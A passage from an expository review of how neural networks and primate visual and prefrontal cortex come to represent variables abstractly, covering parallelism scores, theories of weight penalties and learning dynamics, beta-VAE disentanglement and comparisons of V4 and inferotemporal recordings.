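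These differences in geometry led the researchers to look again at the monkeys' behaviour, where they found a pattern that average accuracy had not shown. Monkey 1's reaction times depended on the shape of the cue, while Monkey 2's depended on the rule. The effects were small, and the effect of the rule in Monkey 1 was of borderline statistical significance.

They then trained 80 recurrent networks on the task by reinforcement learning, each with different random starting weights and a different sequence of trials. They stopped training each network once it answered on at least 99% of trials and was correct on at least 90% of those. Networks that reached these thresholds quickly tended to represent shape more abstractly than rule, while slower networks tended to represent rule more abstractly than shape. The correlation between the length of training and the difference in CCGP (shape minus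 rule) was −0.48. Reaction times were related to the geometry in the same way as in the monkeys, with a correlation of 0.39.

Much of this follows from how the researchers coded the cues. The input had one unit for each shape (vertical rectangle, horizontal rectangle and square) and one for each colour (grey, yellow and purple). Going from "shift" to "stay" changes two shape units for the rectangles and two colour units for the squares, so the two rule arrows are perpendicular and their PS is 0. Going from a square to a rectangle always switches "square" off and "grey" on, which makes up half of the change, so PS for shape is 0.5. Fixed random connections then partly distorted this geometry. A network that learned quickly could keep most of it, while longer training made the rule more prominent. Fascianelli and colleagues give much the same explanation.

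Monkey 2 did take longer to learn the task, because it tended to repeat its previous response. This fits the networks, but with only two monkeys, the match had an even chance of occurring by accident. In a clear mismatch, a readout could easily decode the previous response from the two networks the researchers examined in detail, but only weakly at best from Monkey 2, and not in an abstract format from either monkey. The networks received the previous response as an input when the cue appeared, whereas the monkeys had to remember it.

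### How much the tasks guarantee

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the variables that the networks learned to represent. This choice matters because, in Johnston and Fusi's grid tasks, the same stimuli produced no abstract code when the tasks were designed without regard to the variables underlying the stimuli. Bernardi and colleagues likewise designed the monkeys' task so that context, value and action were independent. If a monkey and a network both learn such a task, we should expect some overlap in the variables they represent abstractly, even if they learn by entirely different mechanisms.

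Johnston and Fusi's network could have passed on its 190-dimensional input almost unchanged, because a linear readout of that input could already perform the random tasks well. The network instead reorganized the input into an abstract format, even when every layer was as wide as the input, so no bottleneck forced it to. Training these networks therefore favours an abstract solution over many others that would work equally well. Similar CCGP scores in brains are weak evidence that brains have the same preference, because other learning processes could produce those scores too.

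The human recordings make it hard to apply this idea directly to the brain. Patients who were told the rules had much the same hippocampal geometry as those who discovered them by trial and error. Slow training on thousands of examples can't explain the instructed patients' geometry unless earlier experience had already supplied its components, as pretraining did for Ito and colleagues' networks.

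Similar populations can also consist of very different units. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) describes networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks with one of two activation functions, the rule that converts a unit's input into its activity. Both versions were more than 95% accurate on every task. For one pair of tasks, 74% of units specialized in one or the other when the activation function prevented negative activity, compared with 30% when it allowed negative activity. A researcher who compared these units with neurons might reach opposite conclusions about functional types depending on the activation function, even though it made almost no difference to performance.

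The four earlier papers are not fully independent either. Stefano Fusi is an author of three, and Mattia Rigotti, who worked on the monkey study, is also an author of the fourth. Testing new predictions would provide stronger evidence than more comparisons of this kind, and Johnston and Fusi offer some. If an animal learns several tasks that depend on only three of a stimulus's five variables, its neurons should represent those three abstractly and the other two in some other format. If it learns only grid tasks, none of the five should become abstract. An abstract code in such an animal would suggest that brains can extract these variables without a task that rewards doing so.

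## Why does training produce abstract representations?

A network can solve its tasks with many different arrangements of activity, so good performance alone can't explain why training so often makes coding directions parallel. Theorists have traced the result to the geometry of the inputs, the geometry of the targets (the outputs the network learns to produce) and the activation function of the units. They have proved parts of this explanation for networks with a single hidden layer.

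### Inputs, targets and activation functions

Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, trained small networks with two common activation functions. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) outputs zero when its total input is negative and leaves positive input unchanged. A tanh unit follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and +1. In the simplest task, four groups of inputs were placed at random, which made them about equally far apart, like the corners of the tetrahedron. The network had to answer "yes" to two groups and "no" to the other two, much like reporting the colour of the four coloured shapes.

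Both kinds of network learned the task, but with different geometries. In tanh networks, PS and CCGP for the answer became high, and groupings of the inputs that the network had not learned became harder to decode. ReLU networks preserved more of the tetrahedron, with lower PS and CCGP, and the unlearned groupings became easier to decode.

ReLU and tanh units develop different selectivity because of how their incoming weights change. Each input moves the weights towards or away from itself by an amount that depends on the slope of the activation function at the unit's total input. Suppose a unit excites the "red" output, and its random starting weights give it a positive total input for the red square and a negative one for the red circle. The slope of a ReLU is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so of the two red items, only the red square changes the weights, and the unit becomes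 more and more selective for red squares. The slope of tanh is positive on both sides of zero, so both red items change the weights. If the response to the red square becomes large, the slope there shrinks and the response to the red circle catches up. The unit ends up responding to red whatever the shape.

Tanh differs from ReLU in two ways that might matter. It levels off at both ends, and it is nearly straight around zero. To test these separately, Alleman and colleagues capped a ReLU at 1, so it levelled off at both ends but still had a corner at zero. Networks of these units behaved almost identically to tanh networks. Shifting the ReLU so that zero fell on its straight part had only a modest effect.

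They also moved the four groups step by step from the tetrahedron to a square on which the task was XOR. On the square, neither tanh nor ReLU networks learned abstract representations, because a single hidden layer cannot turn an XOR problem into an abstract code for the answer. Tanh networks took on the geometry of the targets after even a small step away from the square, while ReLU networks changed gradually. More noise in the training inputs delayed the switch in tanh networks.

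The difference between the activation functions also appeared with 8 or 32 groups of inputs, in networks with up to ten hidden layers, and in convolutional networks trained on small photographs. The size of the difference varied. When the targets had many dimensions, PS was low, much as it was in Johnston and Fusi's grid tasks.

### The cheapest solution

ReLU networks can still become perfectly abstract if training also penalizes large weights. Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2025), in *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*, proved this for a network with one hidden layer. Training minimizes the squared error of the outputs plus a small penalty on the squares of all the weights and biases (a bias is a constant added to a unit's input). The theorem assumes that

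- each output is exactly one of the two-valued variables, coded as +1 or −1;
- every combination of values occurs equally often;
- the inputs for different combinations are perpendicular to one another, or vary at least as much along the directions that carry the variables as along any others;
- the hidden layer has at least two units for each variable.

Under these conditions, every solution with the lowest possible loss has a PS of exactly 1 for every variable.

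A small example shows why the penalty favours parallel arrows. The inputs for four coloured shapes are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and one output reports colour while the other reports shape. In the first arrangement, the hidden layer has one unit per stimulus, with activity a for that stimulus and zero for the other three. Each output needs all four units, with weights of 1/a or −1/a, so the squared output weights add up to 8/a². The squared input weights and biases add up to at least 3.2a². In the second arrangement, the four units respond to red, blue, squares and circles, again with activity a. Each output needs only two units, so the squared output weights add up to 4/a². The squared input weights and biases add up to at least 4.8a², which is more than before because each unit responds to two stimuli. With equal penalties on both sets of weights, and the value of a that minimises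 the total in each case, the total is 10.1 for the first arrangement, which has a PS of 0, and 8.8 for the second, which has a PS of 1.

The theorem covers all possible arrangements, not just the two just compared. Its proof first eliminates the weights. For any given hidden-layer responses, formulas give the best output weights and the smallest input weights that produce those responses. Substituting these weights into the loss makes it depend only on how each hidden unit responds to each training stimulus.

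The order of the units doesn't matter, so Wang and colleagues describe the layer by how much of each response pattern it contains. In this description the loss is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. At the minimum, no extra unit could lower the loss, and each pattern in use must add as little to the loss as any available pattern would, given the combined activity of all the units. Physicists call this a mean-field problem. For ReLU units, Wang and colleagues found that the only patterns that meet this condition are those in which a unit responds equally to all stimuli with one value of one variable and not at all to the rest. In the example with colour and shape, these are the response patterns of the red, blue, square and circle units.

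So the best ReLU network is disentangled in the strict sense, with separate units for each variable. Wang and colleagues also prove that very wide layers of tanh units, or of linear units, which have no threshold or curve, have the same population geometry at the optimum. But those units generally mix the variables, because when responses are small, rotating the best patterns doesn't change the loss. At the optimum, the activation function therefore determines what single units respond to but not whether the population is abstract.

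Alleman and colleagues found that the activation function strongly affects the population, which seems to contradict this. But the learning rule they analyze does not penalize large weights. Without that penalty, there is little to push a network that has already solved its task toward a solution with smaller weights. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, which included the penalty, PS in ReLU networks approached 1 over thousands of passes through the data.

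The result is weaker for deeper networks. Wang and colleagues found a solution in which every hidden layer is abstract, and proved that any small change to it increases the loss. They did not rule out better solutions.

The theorem also predicts that the optimal hidden layer will respond identically to stimuli that share all their labels. Researchers have not always seen this loss of detail. Bernardi and colleagues' digit network kept such stimuli apart, even though its two trained variables were abstract. The weight penalty therefore explains why a network might move towards parallel arrows better than it explains the compromise geometry that researchers found.

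### Two parts that grow at different speeds

Knowing the optimum also doesn't explain how a network reaches it. Yang and colleagues solved the course of training exactly for a network with two variables, one hidden layer and linear units. They split the inputs, the hidden activity and the targets into the constant, shape, colour and interaction parts described earlier. PS for shape is again (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), where ν is the variance of the interaction part divided by that of the shape part, so the change in PS during training depends only on how fast these two parts grow in the hidden layer. They call the shape part the signal and the interaction part the noise, although this "noise" is a feature of the stimuli and doesn't vary from trial to trial.

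Two assumptions keep the mathematics manageable. One is that the four parts are perpendicular to one another and treat the two values of each variable symmetrically, so they don't mix during training. The other is that the output weights always have their best values for the current hidden activity, as if they learned much faster than the input weights. Each part then has its own equation:

dλ/dt = 2γλxy / (1 + γλ)²

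Here λ is the part's strength in the hidden layer (proportional to its variance), x and y are its strengths in the inputs and the targets, and γ is large when the penalty on output weights is weak.

If a part is missing from the inputs or the targets, x or y is zero and λ never grows. While a part is weak, the denominator is close to 1 and λ grows exponentially at the rate 2γxy. Once the part is strong, the readout already predicts that part of the targets well, so little error remains to drive learning and λ grows only with the square root of xy times the training time.

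Suppose that the inputs form a tetrahedron, so their ratio ν is 1, and that the network has three outputs: shape, colour and a weak XOR signal of 0.2 or −0.2. The ratio for the targets is 0.2², or 0.04. At first, the interaction part grows at only 4% of the rate of the shape part, so the arrows for shape quickly become more parallel. Late in training, the two strengths settle into a ratio of √0.04, or 0.2. In general, the final PS is

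(1 − √(νₓνᵧ)) / (1 + √(νₓνᵧ))

where νₓ and νᵧ are the ratios for the inputs and the targets. Here it is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. The inputs have a PS of 0 and the targets a PS of 0.92, so the hidden layer ends up between them.

If either ratio is zero, the final PS is 1. Separate labels for shape and colour contain no interaction, so for linear networks the formula agrees with Wang and colleagues' result. The formula also covers targets that contain an interaction. According to Yang and colleagues, the targets in next-word prediction can contain one, because the word that follows is a sample from many possible words.

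### Overshoot and the size of the starting weights

In the example, PS rises past its final value of 0.67, peaks, and then falls back, because the shape part reaches its slow phase while the interaction part is still growing exponentially. Yang and colleagues prove that this happens whenever νₓνᵧ is between 0 and 1 and the initial PS is below its final value.

The peak's height depends on the starting weights. The table applies their equations to the example, with the shape and interaction parts equally strong at the start.

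| Starting strength of both parts (γλ) | Highest PS during training | Final PS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Strength is proportional to the square of the weights, so the starting weights in each row are about three times as large as in the row above. Machine-learning researchers call learning rich when training reorganizes the hidden layer, and lazy when the hidden layer stays close to its random starting point and training mainly changes the readout. Small starting weights lead to rich learning and large ones to lazy learning. With very small starting weights, the shape part can grow by a very large factor before the interaction part becomes noticeable, so PS comes close to 1.

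The time that PS spends near 1 grows without limit as the starting weights shrink, in proportion to the logarithm of one over the starting strength. A researcher who stopped training during this period would see an almost perfectly abstract code that seemed permanent, even though the final value of PS is 0.67. When the starting strength is large, the hidden layer changes very slowly, and the time it needs grows with the square of that strength. PS in a lazy network may therefore never get near its final value in a practical training run.

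### Depth

Adding hidden layers brings the final representation closer to the targets. If all the layers grow in step, the final ratio for a linear network with L hidden layers is

νₓ^(1/(L+1)) × νᵧ^(L/(L+1))

With one hidden layer, this is the square root in the earlier formula, and PS in the example is 0.67. With five, the ratio in the last layer is 0.04^(5/6), or 0.068. Each layer multiplies the ratio by about 0.58, so PS in the five layers is 0.26, 0.49, 0.67, 0.79 and 0.87. More layers would bring the last layer's PS closer to the targets' own 0.92, but not above it.

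If the targets are less abstract than the inputs, the same formula implies that the last layer becomes less abstract as the network gets deeper.

### What a nonlinearity changes

Yang and colleagues extend the theory to nonlinear units by assuming one extremely wide hidden layer in which the total inputs to different units follow a bell-shaped distribution. For an S-shaped activation function similar to tanh, the final PS stays close to the linear prediction. For ReLUs, the final PS depends much more on the inputs and much less on the targets.

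When the targets have no interaction, a linear network always reaches a PS of 1. But if shape and colour are equally strong, and neither the targets nor the initial hidden activity has a constant part, a ReLU network reaches 1 only when the ratio νₓ is at most 1. The final PS is 0.75 at a ratio of 1.5, 0.12 at 3, and negative above about 3.5. As the ratio grows further, PS approaches −1, meaning that the two shape arrows point in nearly opposite directions. These PS values are calculated from the total inputs to the ReLUs, not their outputs.

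This gives a theoretical reason for the difference that Alleman and colleagues observed. The limit of 1 also matches the condition in Wang and colleagues' theorem, although the two groups used different mathematics. They match because, with four stimuli, the interaction is the only non-constant part of the input that carries neither label. The limit is higher for a leaky ReLU, which passes on a fraction of any negative input instead of setting it to zero. If it passes on a fifth, the limit is 2.25.

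Yang and colleagues also proved that, for both S-shaped units and ReLUs, leaky or not, the PS of the units' activity equals the PS of their total input multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. The nonlinearity can therefore weaken abstraction but never strengthen it. For example, if the total inputs for the four coloured shapes form a perfect square centred on zero, their PS is 1, but the activity of a wide layer of ReLUs has a PS of only about 0.47. The PS drops because cutting off negative inputs adds an interaction part that the square did not have.

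In Wang and colleagues' optimal network, by contrast, PS is 1 after the ReLUs. Its units never receive negative input, so the ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged. Yang and colleagues' bell-shaped distribution rules this out because it makes about half of the total inputs negative whenever the layer has no constant part. The theorem about weakening therefore applies to layers whose units have varied, roughly random responses, but not to every network that training can produce.

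### A test on images

Yang and colleagues tested their predictions on 3dshapes, a set of computer-generated pictures of a single object in a room. They used red and blue cubes and spheres, while the colours of the floor and walls and the object's size and orientation varied freely. The targets contained a shape part, a colour part and an added interaction.

They trained small ResNets, convolutional networks whose blocks add their input to their output, and trained each version from 20 random starting points. In two-block networks with a target ratio of 0.01, increasing the variance of the starting weights from 0.03 to 30 lowered the highest PS in the last layer, as the theory predicts. With a target ratio of 0.25, the PS at the end of training increased with the number of blocks, from two to eight. It also rose from layer to layer within the eight-block networks.

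These networks are nonlinear and deep, and their output weights were trained together with the others, so the agreement suggests that the main effects don't depend on the simplifying assumptions. But the experiments test only the direction of the effects, which other explanations could also predict. For example, changing the variance of the starting weights a thousandfold also affects how much a network can learn in 50 passes through the data.

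In a separate network with two convolutional layers, PS changed direction during training and levelled off well below 1. The target ratio was 0.125, so the PS of the targets was only 0.78. Levelling off below 1 is weak evidence for the full theory, because a network that just copied the geometry of its targets would also level off below 1. The change of direction is more informative, because simpler theories that describe only the end of training can't explain it.

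### Why a code might line up with single units

Parallel arrows can point in any direction, so explaining why they are parallel doesn't explain why some populations have separate units for each variable. In 2023 James Whittington and colleagues argued that two biological constraints favour such units: firing rates can't fall below zero, and activity uses energy.

The pure neurons A and B in the earlier table could represent the square with fewer spikes than C and D, which rotate it by 45 degrees. Smaller rotations also use more energy than no rotation. If a pure neuron's rate is a baseline plus or minus r, the baseline must be at least r. Rotating the square by an angle θ of up to 45 degrees raises this minimum to r(cos θ + sin θ), because for one of the four stimuli both variables lower the neuron's rate. The minimum is 1.37r at 30 degrees and 1.41r at 45 degrees. When all four stimuli are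 equally common, the baseline is also the average rate, so every rotation away from the axes increases energy use. Saving energy therefore favours disentangled units, but it doesn't make the population more abstract, because rotation leaves PS at 1. If rates could be negative, the baseline could be zero and the average rate would be the same at every angle.

Wang and colleagues prove a related result with a penalty on weights but none on activity. ReLU units, whose activity can't be negative, specialize, while tanh units develop mixed selectivity. This result is also consistent with the networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks, where many more units specialized when the activation function prevented negative activity.

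Competition between units can enforce specialization more strictly. In a winner-take-all group, the unit with the largest input has an activity of 1 and all the others are silent. Cortical circuits may do something similar when active neurons excite inhibitory cells that suppress neighbouring neurons. *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein, 2026) studies a deep network whose last hidden layer consists of several such groups. It assumes that there are as many groups as variables, that each group has one unit for every value of a variable, and that every combination of values can occur. If each task depends on a weighted sum over the values, and the network perfectly solves enough tasks that vary sufficiently, then each group must represent one variable, with one unit per value.

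Suppose the hidden layer has two groups of two units, and one group represents colour while the other represents the XOR of colour and shape. This code distinguishes all four stimuli, but a linear readout can't recover shape, because shape depends on the combination of the two groups. A network that must output both colour and shape through such a readout therefore has to give each variable its own group. The general proof works the same way. Perfect performance implies that the original variables are a linear function of the hidden layer. Both are codes with one winner per group, and the only linear functions from one such code to the other rename the groups and the units within them.

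The theorem guarantees the form of a perfect solution, but not that training will find one. Gutheil and colleagues used a random network to scramble five variables with five values each, then tested another network on 30 tasks involving those variables. Three of five runs solved the tasks perfectly. Softmax, a softer form of competition, tended to leave no clear winner, and the resulting code was too blurred to separate the variables.

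### Which assumptions could hold in a brain?

All the networks in these theories learn by gradient descent, which changes each weight in the direction that most reduces the loss. The brain may not do this exactly, but *Evolution of neural activity in circuits bridging sensory and abstract knowledge* cites several studies showing that biologically plausible rules can at least approximate it. The penalty on large weights also has a rough counterpart in the brain, since synapses take up space and use energy. Nothing suggests that the brain's penalty is the sum of squared weights used in the theorems, but the argument that fewer and weaker connections favour shared directions might still hold with a different formula.

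Perpendicular inputs are plausible in some parts of the brain. Wang and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus may recode experiences so that they overlap less, which would help downstream areas learn abstract codes. High-dimensional and abstract representations would then be successive stages of the same process. Researchers often design experiments so that the combinations of variables are separate and equally frequent, but such combinations are rare in nature, where variables such as the ripeness and color of berries are often correlated.

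The training targets in the theory are harder to match to an animal's experience. Wang and colleagues' theorems assume that the network is trained on the correct value of every variable for every stimulus. Animals seldom get this much feedback, although Johnston and Fusi's simulations suggest that feedback on one task at a time only raises the number of tasks required. An animal's correct responses may also depend on interactions between variables. In the monkeys' hidden-rule task, the correct action was the exclusive-or of the context and the pair an image belonged to. Yang and colleagues' equation implies that such a target strengthens the interaction part of the representation and works against an abstract code for context. The code for context in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex did stop being abstract when the image appeared, but the match is loose because the equation describes slow learning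 and the recordings show a change within a single trial.

Assuming that the readout is always optimal simplifies the mathematics. Yang and colleagues found the same qualitative behaviour in a simulation where both sets of weights learned at the same rate, so this assumption may matter little. The prediction of pure units is a more serious problem. Cortical firing rates can't be negative, yet Posani and colleagues found no distinct types of neuron in 40 of the 43 mouse regions they tested. Real neurons may behave more like tanh units, since many have a baseline firing rate that can rise or fall and all have a maximum rate. Wang and colleagues propose that differences of this kind between areas could explain why selectivity varies across the brain.

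Experimenters could test the theory of overshoot in animals, because it concerns the learning of a single task. The theory predicts that when correct responses depend partly on an interaction between variables, a variable's coding directions will first become more parallel and then less so as training continues. The monkey recordings could not have shown this because they began after training.

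## Do vision networks and visual cortex separate variables in the same way?

Training can make a network's coding directions parallel without aligning them with single units, so a network and a brain could have similar population geometry even if their individual units and neurons respond very differently. Researchers have compared vision networks with the visual cortex at both the population and single-neuron levels. Most of the recordings come from the ventral stream, the series of brain areas that monkeys and people use to recognize objects. Area V4 is in the middle of the stream, and the inferotemporal cortex (IT) is at the end.

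### Single units and single neurons

The strictest claim is that single units in a network match single neurons. Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, tested this with the beta variational autoencoder (beta-VAE). An encoder summarizes a picture with 50 latent units, and a decoder reconstructs the picture from them. The encoder gives each unit a mean and a standard deviation, and the decoder receives a random draw from that distribution. Training maximizes the average of

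log-probability of the picture given the draw − β × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the units' distributions are from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A unit that ignores the picture can keep that distribution at no cost. If a unit's values across all pictures have a standard deviation of 1, and it reports each value with a standard deviation of 0.1, its average KL is about 2.3. With β = 4, it must therefore raise the log-probability by more than 9.2 to be worth using. A high β leaves only a few units in use, and these often correspond to features that people can name, such as age or a smile.

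The network learned from 2,100 greyscale photographs of faces, without labels. In an earlier experiment, two macaques had viewed mirror images of the same faces while researchers recorded 159 neurons in AM, one of the face patches of IT, where many neurons respond mainly to faces. Higgins and colleagues predicted each neuron's responses from the latent units with a regression method that sets many weights to zero. Their alignment score for a neuron is 1 if only one latent unit contributes to the prediction and 0 if all units contribute equally. If two of ten units contribute equally and the others contribute nothing, the score is 0.70. A model's overall score gives more weight to neurons with larger regression weights.

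They trained 400 networks, ten from random starting points for each of 40 values of β. They kept the 51 networks whose latent units agreed best with those of other networks with the same β. This selection required no labels or neural data. For comparison, they used autoencoders without the extra penalty, statistical decompositions of the pictures, two networks trained to recognize individual faces, and the active appearance model, which relies on 80 landmarks placed by hand on each face.

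The beta-VAEs had significantly higher alignment scores than all of these. They scored about as high as random groups of up to 50 real neurons did when those groups were compared with the whole recorded population. When Higgins and colleagues replaced the neurons with random weighted averages of neurons, the scores fell almost to those of a random model. This suggests that the match depends on what single neurons respond to, not just on the information in the population.

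But this match covers only a small part of what the neurons encode. Only about 10% of neurons had a single latent unit that explained more than half as much of their variance as 50 units of the active appearance model did. Neurons that no latent unit could predict did not lower the score. People also agreed only partly on what the units meant. When 300 people chose from 17 descriptions for each of 11 units, an average of 32% chose the most popular one, compared with 12% expected by chance.

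The number of units also affects the score, since two equal weights among 50 units give 0.82 instead of 0.70. All the beta-VAEs had 50 latent units, while most of the other models had between 10 and 50. The number of units is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the beta-VAE also scored better on a measure based on simple correlations.

Later work has extended the method and questioned how much β matters. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) applied a similar score to neurons in MT, an area that processes motion. A VAE with latent units at several levels aligned much better with these neurons than an ordinary VAE, mainly because of its hierarchy. In *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles*, Soulos and Isik (2024) found that disentangled latent units also predict people's functional MRI responses to faces. But each MRI measurement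 pools the activity of many neurons, so it can't test whether single neurons match single units.

### Why data alone do not fix the axes

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee disentanglement from unlabelled data alone. Suppose age and face width vary independently across a set of pictures, each with a standard normal distribution. Their sum and their difference, both divided by √2, form a second pair of variables that are also independent and normally distributed. This second pair is entangled, because a change in age alone changes both variables. But a decoder that first converts them back to age and face width can produce exactly the same pictures, so no number of pictures can show which pair is the right one.

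The theorem covers any two or more independent continuous variables, including those whose distribution changes under rotation. They can always be remixed in infinitely many ways so that every new variable depends on every old one and the overall distribution stays the same. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 networks with six methods on seven data sets. They found that the random starting point and the training settings mattered more than the method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled networks without labels. Higgins and colleagues' selection method assumes that well-disentangled networks converge on the same units.

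Seeing the same faces therefore can't by itself explain why a network and a brain would share axes. Something in each must favour these axes over others. In a VAE, an important influence is that the encoder adds noise to each latent unit separately. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) links this separate noise to a decoder in which different units change the picture in perpendicular directions.

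Suppose that age changes the pixels three times as strongly as face width does. The loss is lowest when the network encodes age precisely and width with more noise. After a rotation of 45 degrees, each unit encodes both variables, so the network can't give age and width different amounts of noise. When the noise is small, the rotation raises the minimum loss by about 0.5β per picture. If age and width changed the pixels equally, the rotation wouldn't change the minimum loss.

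In the brain, the limits on firing rates and energy described earlier may favour such axes instead. If different constraints select the same axes, a match between latent units and neurons doesn't show that the brain minimizes anything like the beta-VAE's loss. The biological importance of faces or food doesn't fully explain selective neurons either. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* points out that selective units also develop in networks for which these categories have no such importance.

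Theorists have since found conditions that fix the axes. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) proves that the axes can be recovered, up to their order and scale, if independent factors change the data in perpendicular directions. There are exceptions, such as when several factors are normally distributed. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that if two networks solve a hard enough task with few enough resources, and adjacent layers in one match their counterparts in the other up to a linear transformation, then their single units must match too. Neither paper shows that the visual cortex meets its conditions.

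*Complete or Sparse* (2026) tested a related prediction on recordings from IT in two macaques (58 neurons from one and 110 from the other). Neurons that an automatic interpretability score rated as more selective tended to have a closer counterpart in the comparison system. This supports a match for some neurons, but it can't show that the selective ones encode the true variables behind the images, because nobody knows what those variables are for natural images.

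### Perpendicular directions or lost information

A brain or network can keep variables apart without giving each its own units. Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, distinguish two ways to stop an object's pose from interfering with a readout of its identity. An invariant representation discards the pose. A factorized one keeps it, but in directions perpendicular to those that carry identity and the other variables. They define

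factorization = 1 − (variance due to the variable that falls within the other variables' subspace) / (all variance due to the variable)

invariance = 1 − (variance due to the variable) / (total variance)

They find the other variables' subspace by averaging the responses over the variable of interest and taking the principal components that capture 90% of the remaining variance. The coloured shapes show how these measures differ from the parallelism score.

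| Arrangement | PS for shape | Factorization of shape | Invariance to shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Parallelogram, equal sides at 45 degrees | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tetrahedron | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Line, with colour only | Undefined | Undefined | 1 |

Lindsey and Issa expect a fully factorized representation to be highly abstract, but the tetrahedron is an exception under this definition. Averaging over shape leaves only a colour direction. Both shape arrows are perpendicular to that direction, so the tetrahedron is fully factorized, but it is not highly abstract because the shape arrows are also perpendicular to each other.

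They applied the measures to recordings from V4 and IT of macaques viewing 64 objects in varying positions and poses on varying backgrounds. Both factorization and invariance increased from V4 to IT. To test whether factorization helps a linear readout of object identity, they rotated the average responses to the objects so that differences between objects fell along the directions in which responses to a single object varied most. This left invariance unchanged but greatly reduced the readout's accuracy in both areas. Since the rotation was as unfavourable as possible, the result shows that some factorization is necessary for an accurate readout, but not how much the increase from V4 to IT improves accuracy.

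Lindsey and Issa then measured factorization and invariance in a large collection of artificial networks, mostly versions of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network from the mid-2010s. They varied the background, lighting, object pose and camera viewpoint one at a time. Trained networks had higher factorization than an untrained one for all four variables. Their invariance was generally higher for background and lighting but lower for pose and viewpoint.

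Networks with higher factorization also tended to fit brain and behavioural data better, across 12 data sets from monkeys and people. Greater invariance to pose or viewpoint was not associated with a better fit. Factorization still helped predict a network's fit after Lindsey and Issa accounted for how accurately the network classified objects, and the pattern held among networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture. This evidence is correlational. Lindsey and Issa did not train networks to differ only in factorization, so networks that factorize well may fit the brain better because of something else they learned.

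This weaker, population-level claim allows individual neurons to mix variables. In theoretical work, *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) similarly gives conditions for recovering a whole subspace for each factor, which suits variables such as pose that have several dimensions. But a measure that ignores axes can miss real differences. In *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks*, Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025) note that networks trained on one task predict activity throughout the human visual system surprisingly well. Yet they found that the main components differ between pathways, with faces, places and food prominent in the ventral stream, and social interactions and hand actions in the lateral one. They therefore developed an axis-sensitive comparison.

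### Naturalness and limbs

Yang and colleagues measured parallelism itself in V4 and IT. They chose four categories from the public version of the recordings that Lindsey and Issa used, and arranged them like the four coloured shapes.

| | No limbs | Limbs |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Boats | Tables |
| Natural | Fruits | Animals |

The recordings included 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT, so Yang and colleagues repeatedly drew 88 of the IT sites to compare equal numbers. PS was higher in IT than in V4 by 0.68 for both variables. Readouts trained in one context also transferred better to the other in IT than in V4.

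| Transfer accuracy | V4 | IT |
|---|---|---|
| Limbs | 37% | 60% |
| Naturalness | 39% | 66% |

One monkey supplied 70 of the V4 sites but only 58 of the IT sites, so differences between the animals could have affected the comparison. But the difference between V4 and IT was even larger in that monkey alone, and the other monkey showed a noisier difference in the same direction.

The two variables don't provide independent tests, because a larger interaction part lowers PS for both. A single difference between V4 and IT could therefore produce both results. Here the interaction separates boats and animals from tables and fruits, so any visual feature that boats happen to share with the animals, such as a similar outline, would contribute to it.

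The accuracies below 50% suggest that this grouping is important in V4. Among the categories with limbs, the arrow for the grouping runs from tables to animals, like the naturalness arrow. Among those without limbs, it runs from fruits to boats, which is the naturalness arrow reversed. The grouping's PS is therefore the negative of the PS for naturalness, and its transfer accuracy is 100% minus the accuracy for naturalness. The table implies that a readout of the grouping would transfer with 61% to 63% accuracy in V4, about as well as readouts of limbs and naturalness transfer in IT.

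V4 may thus be as abstract as IT, but for a different variable. The result still supports the view that IT organizes objects by categories people recognize more than V4 does, but it doesn't show that abstraction increases along the ventral stream for variables in general. Testing every balanced dichotomy of a larger set of categories, as Bernardi and colleagues did with eight conditions, would be more informative.

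Yang and colleagues predicted the increase from their theorem that deeper layers become more abstract when a network's targets are more abstract than its inputs. They found the same trend in DINOv3, a large vision network that learned from images without labels and is much newer than the networks in Lindsey and Issa's collection. They showed it 4,000 of the 3dshapes pictures of cubes and spheres and averaged its activity over all parts of each picture. PS for shape rose through its 24 blocks of layers.

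However, the network and the monkeys were tested on different variables. A cube and a sphere differ in simple geometry, whereas a table and an animal both have limbs but look very different. The monkey data also compare only two areas, so the agreement rests on one increase in the predicted direction. Measuring PS for naturalness and limbs in DINOv3, using the pictures the monkeys saw, would show whether its early layers also favour the unnamed grouping and its later layers do the opposite.

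### A code that changes within a trial

All these comparisons represent each picture by one fixed pattern of neural activity. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* that this is inaccurate for faces. They recorded from two face patches in macaques, ML and the more anterior AM, while the animals viewed 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects for 150 milliseconds each. They described each picture by 60 features from AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. They then found, separately for faces and objects, the direction in this feature space along which each neuron's response increased most.

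From about 50 to 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the directions for faces and objects were similar. Both pointed towards the part of the space where faces lie, which is useful for detecting a face. Then, within 20 milliseconds, the direction for faces changed, while the direction for objects stayed the same. In the two main dimensions of the space, the direction for faces clearly reversed in 62% of ML neurons and 57% of AM neurons.

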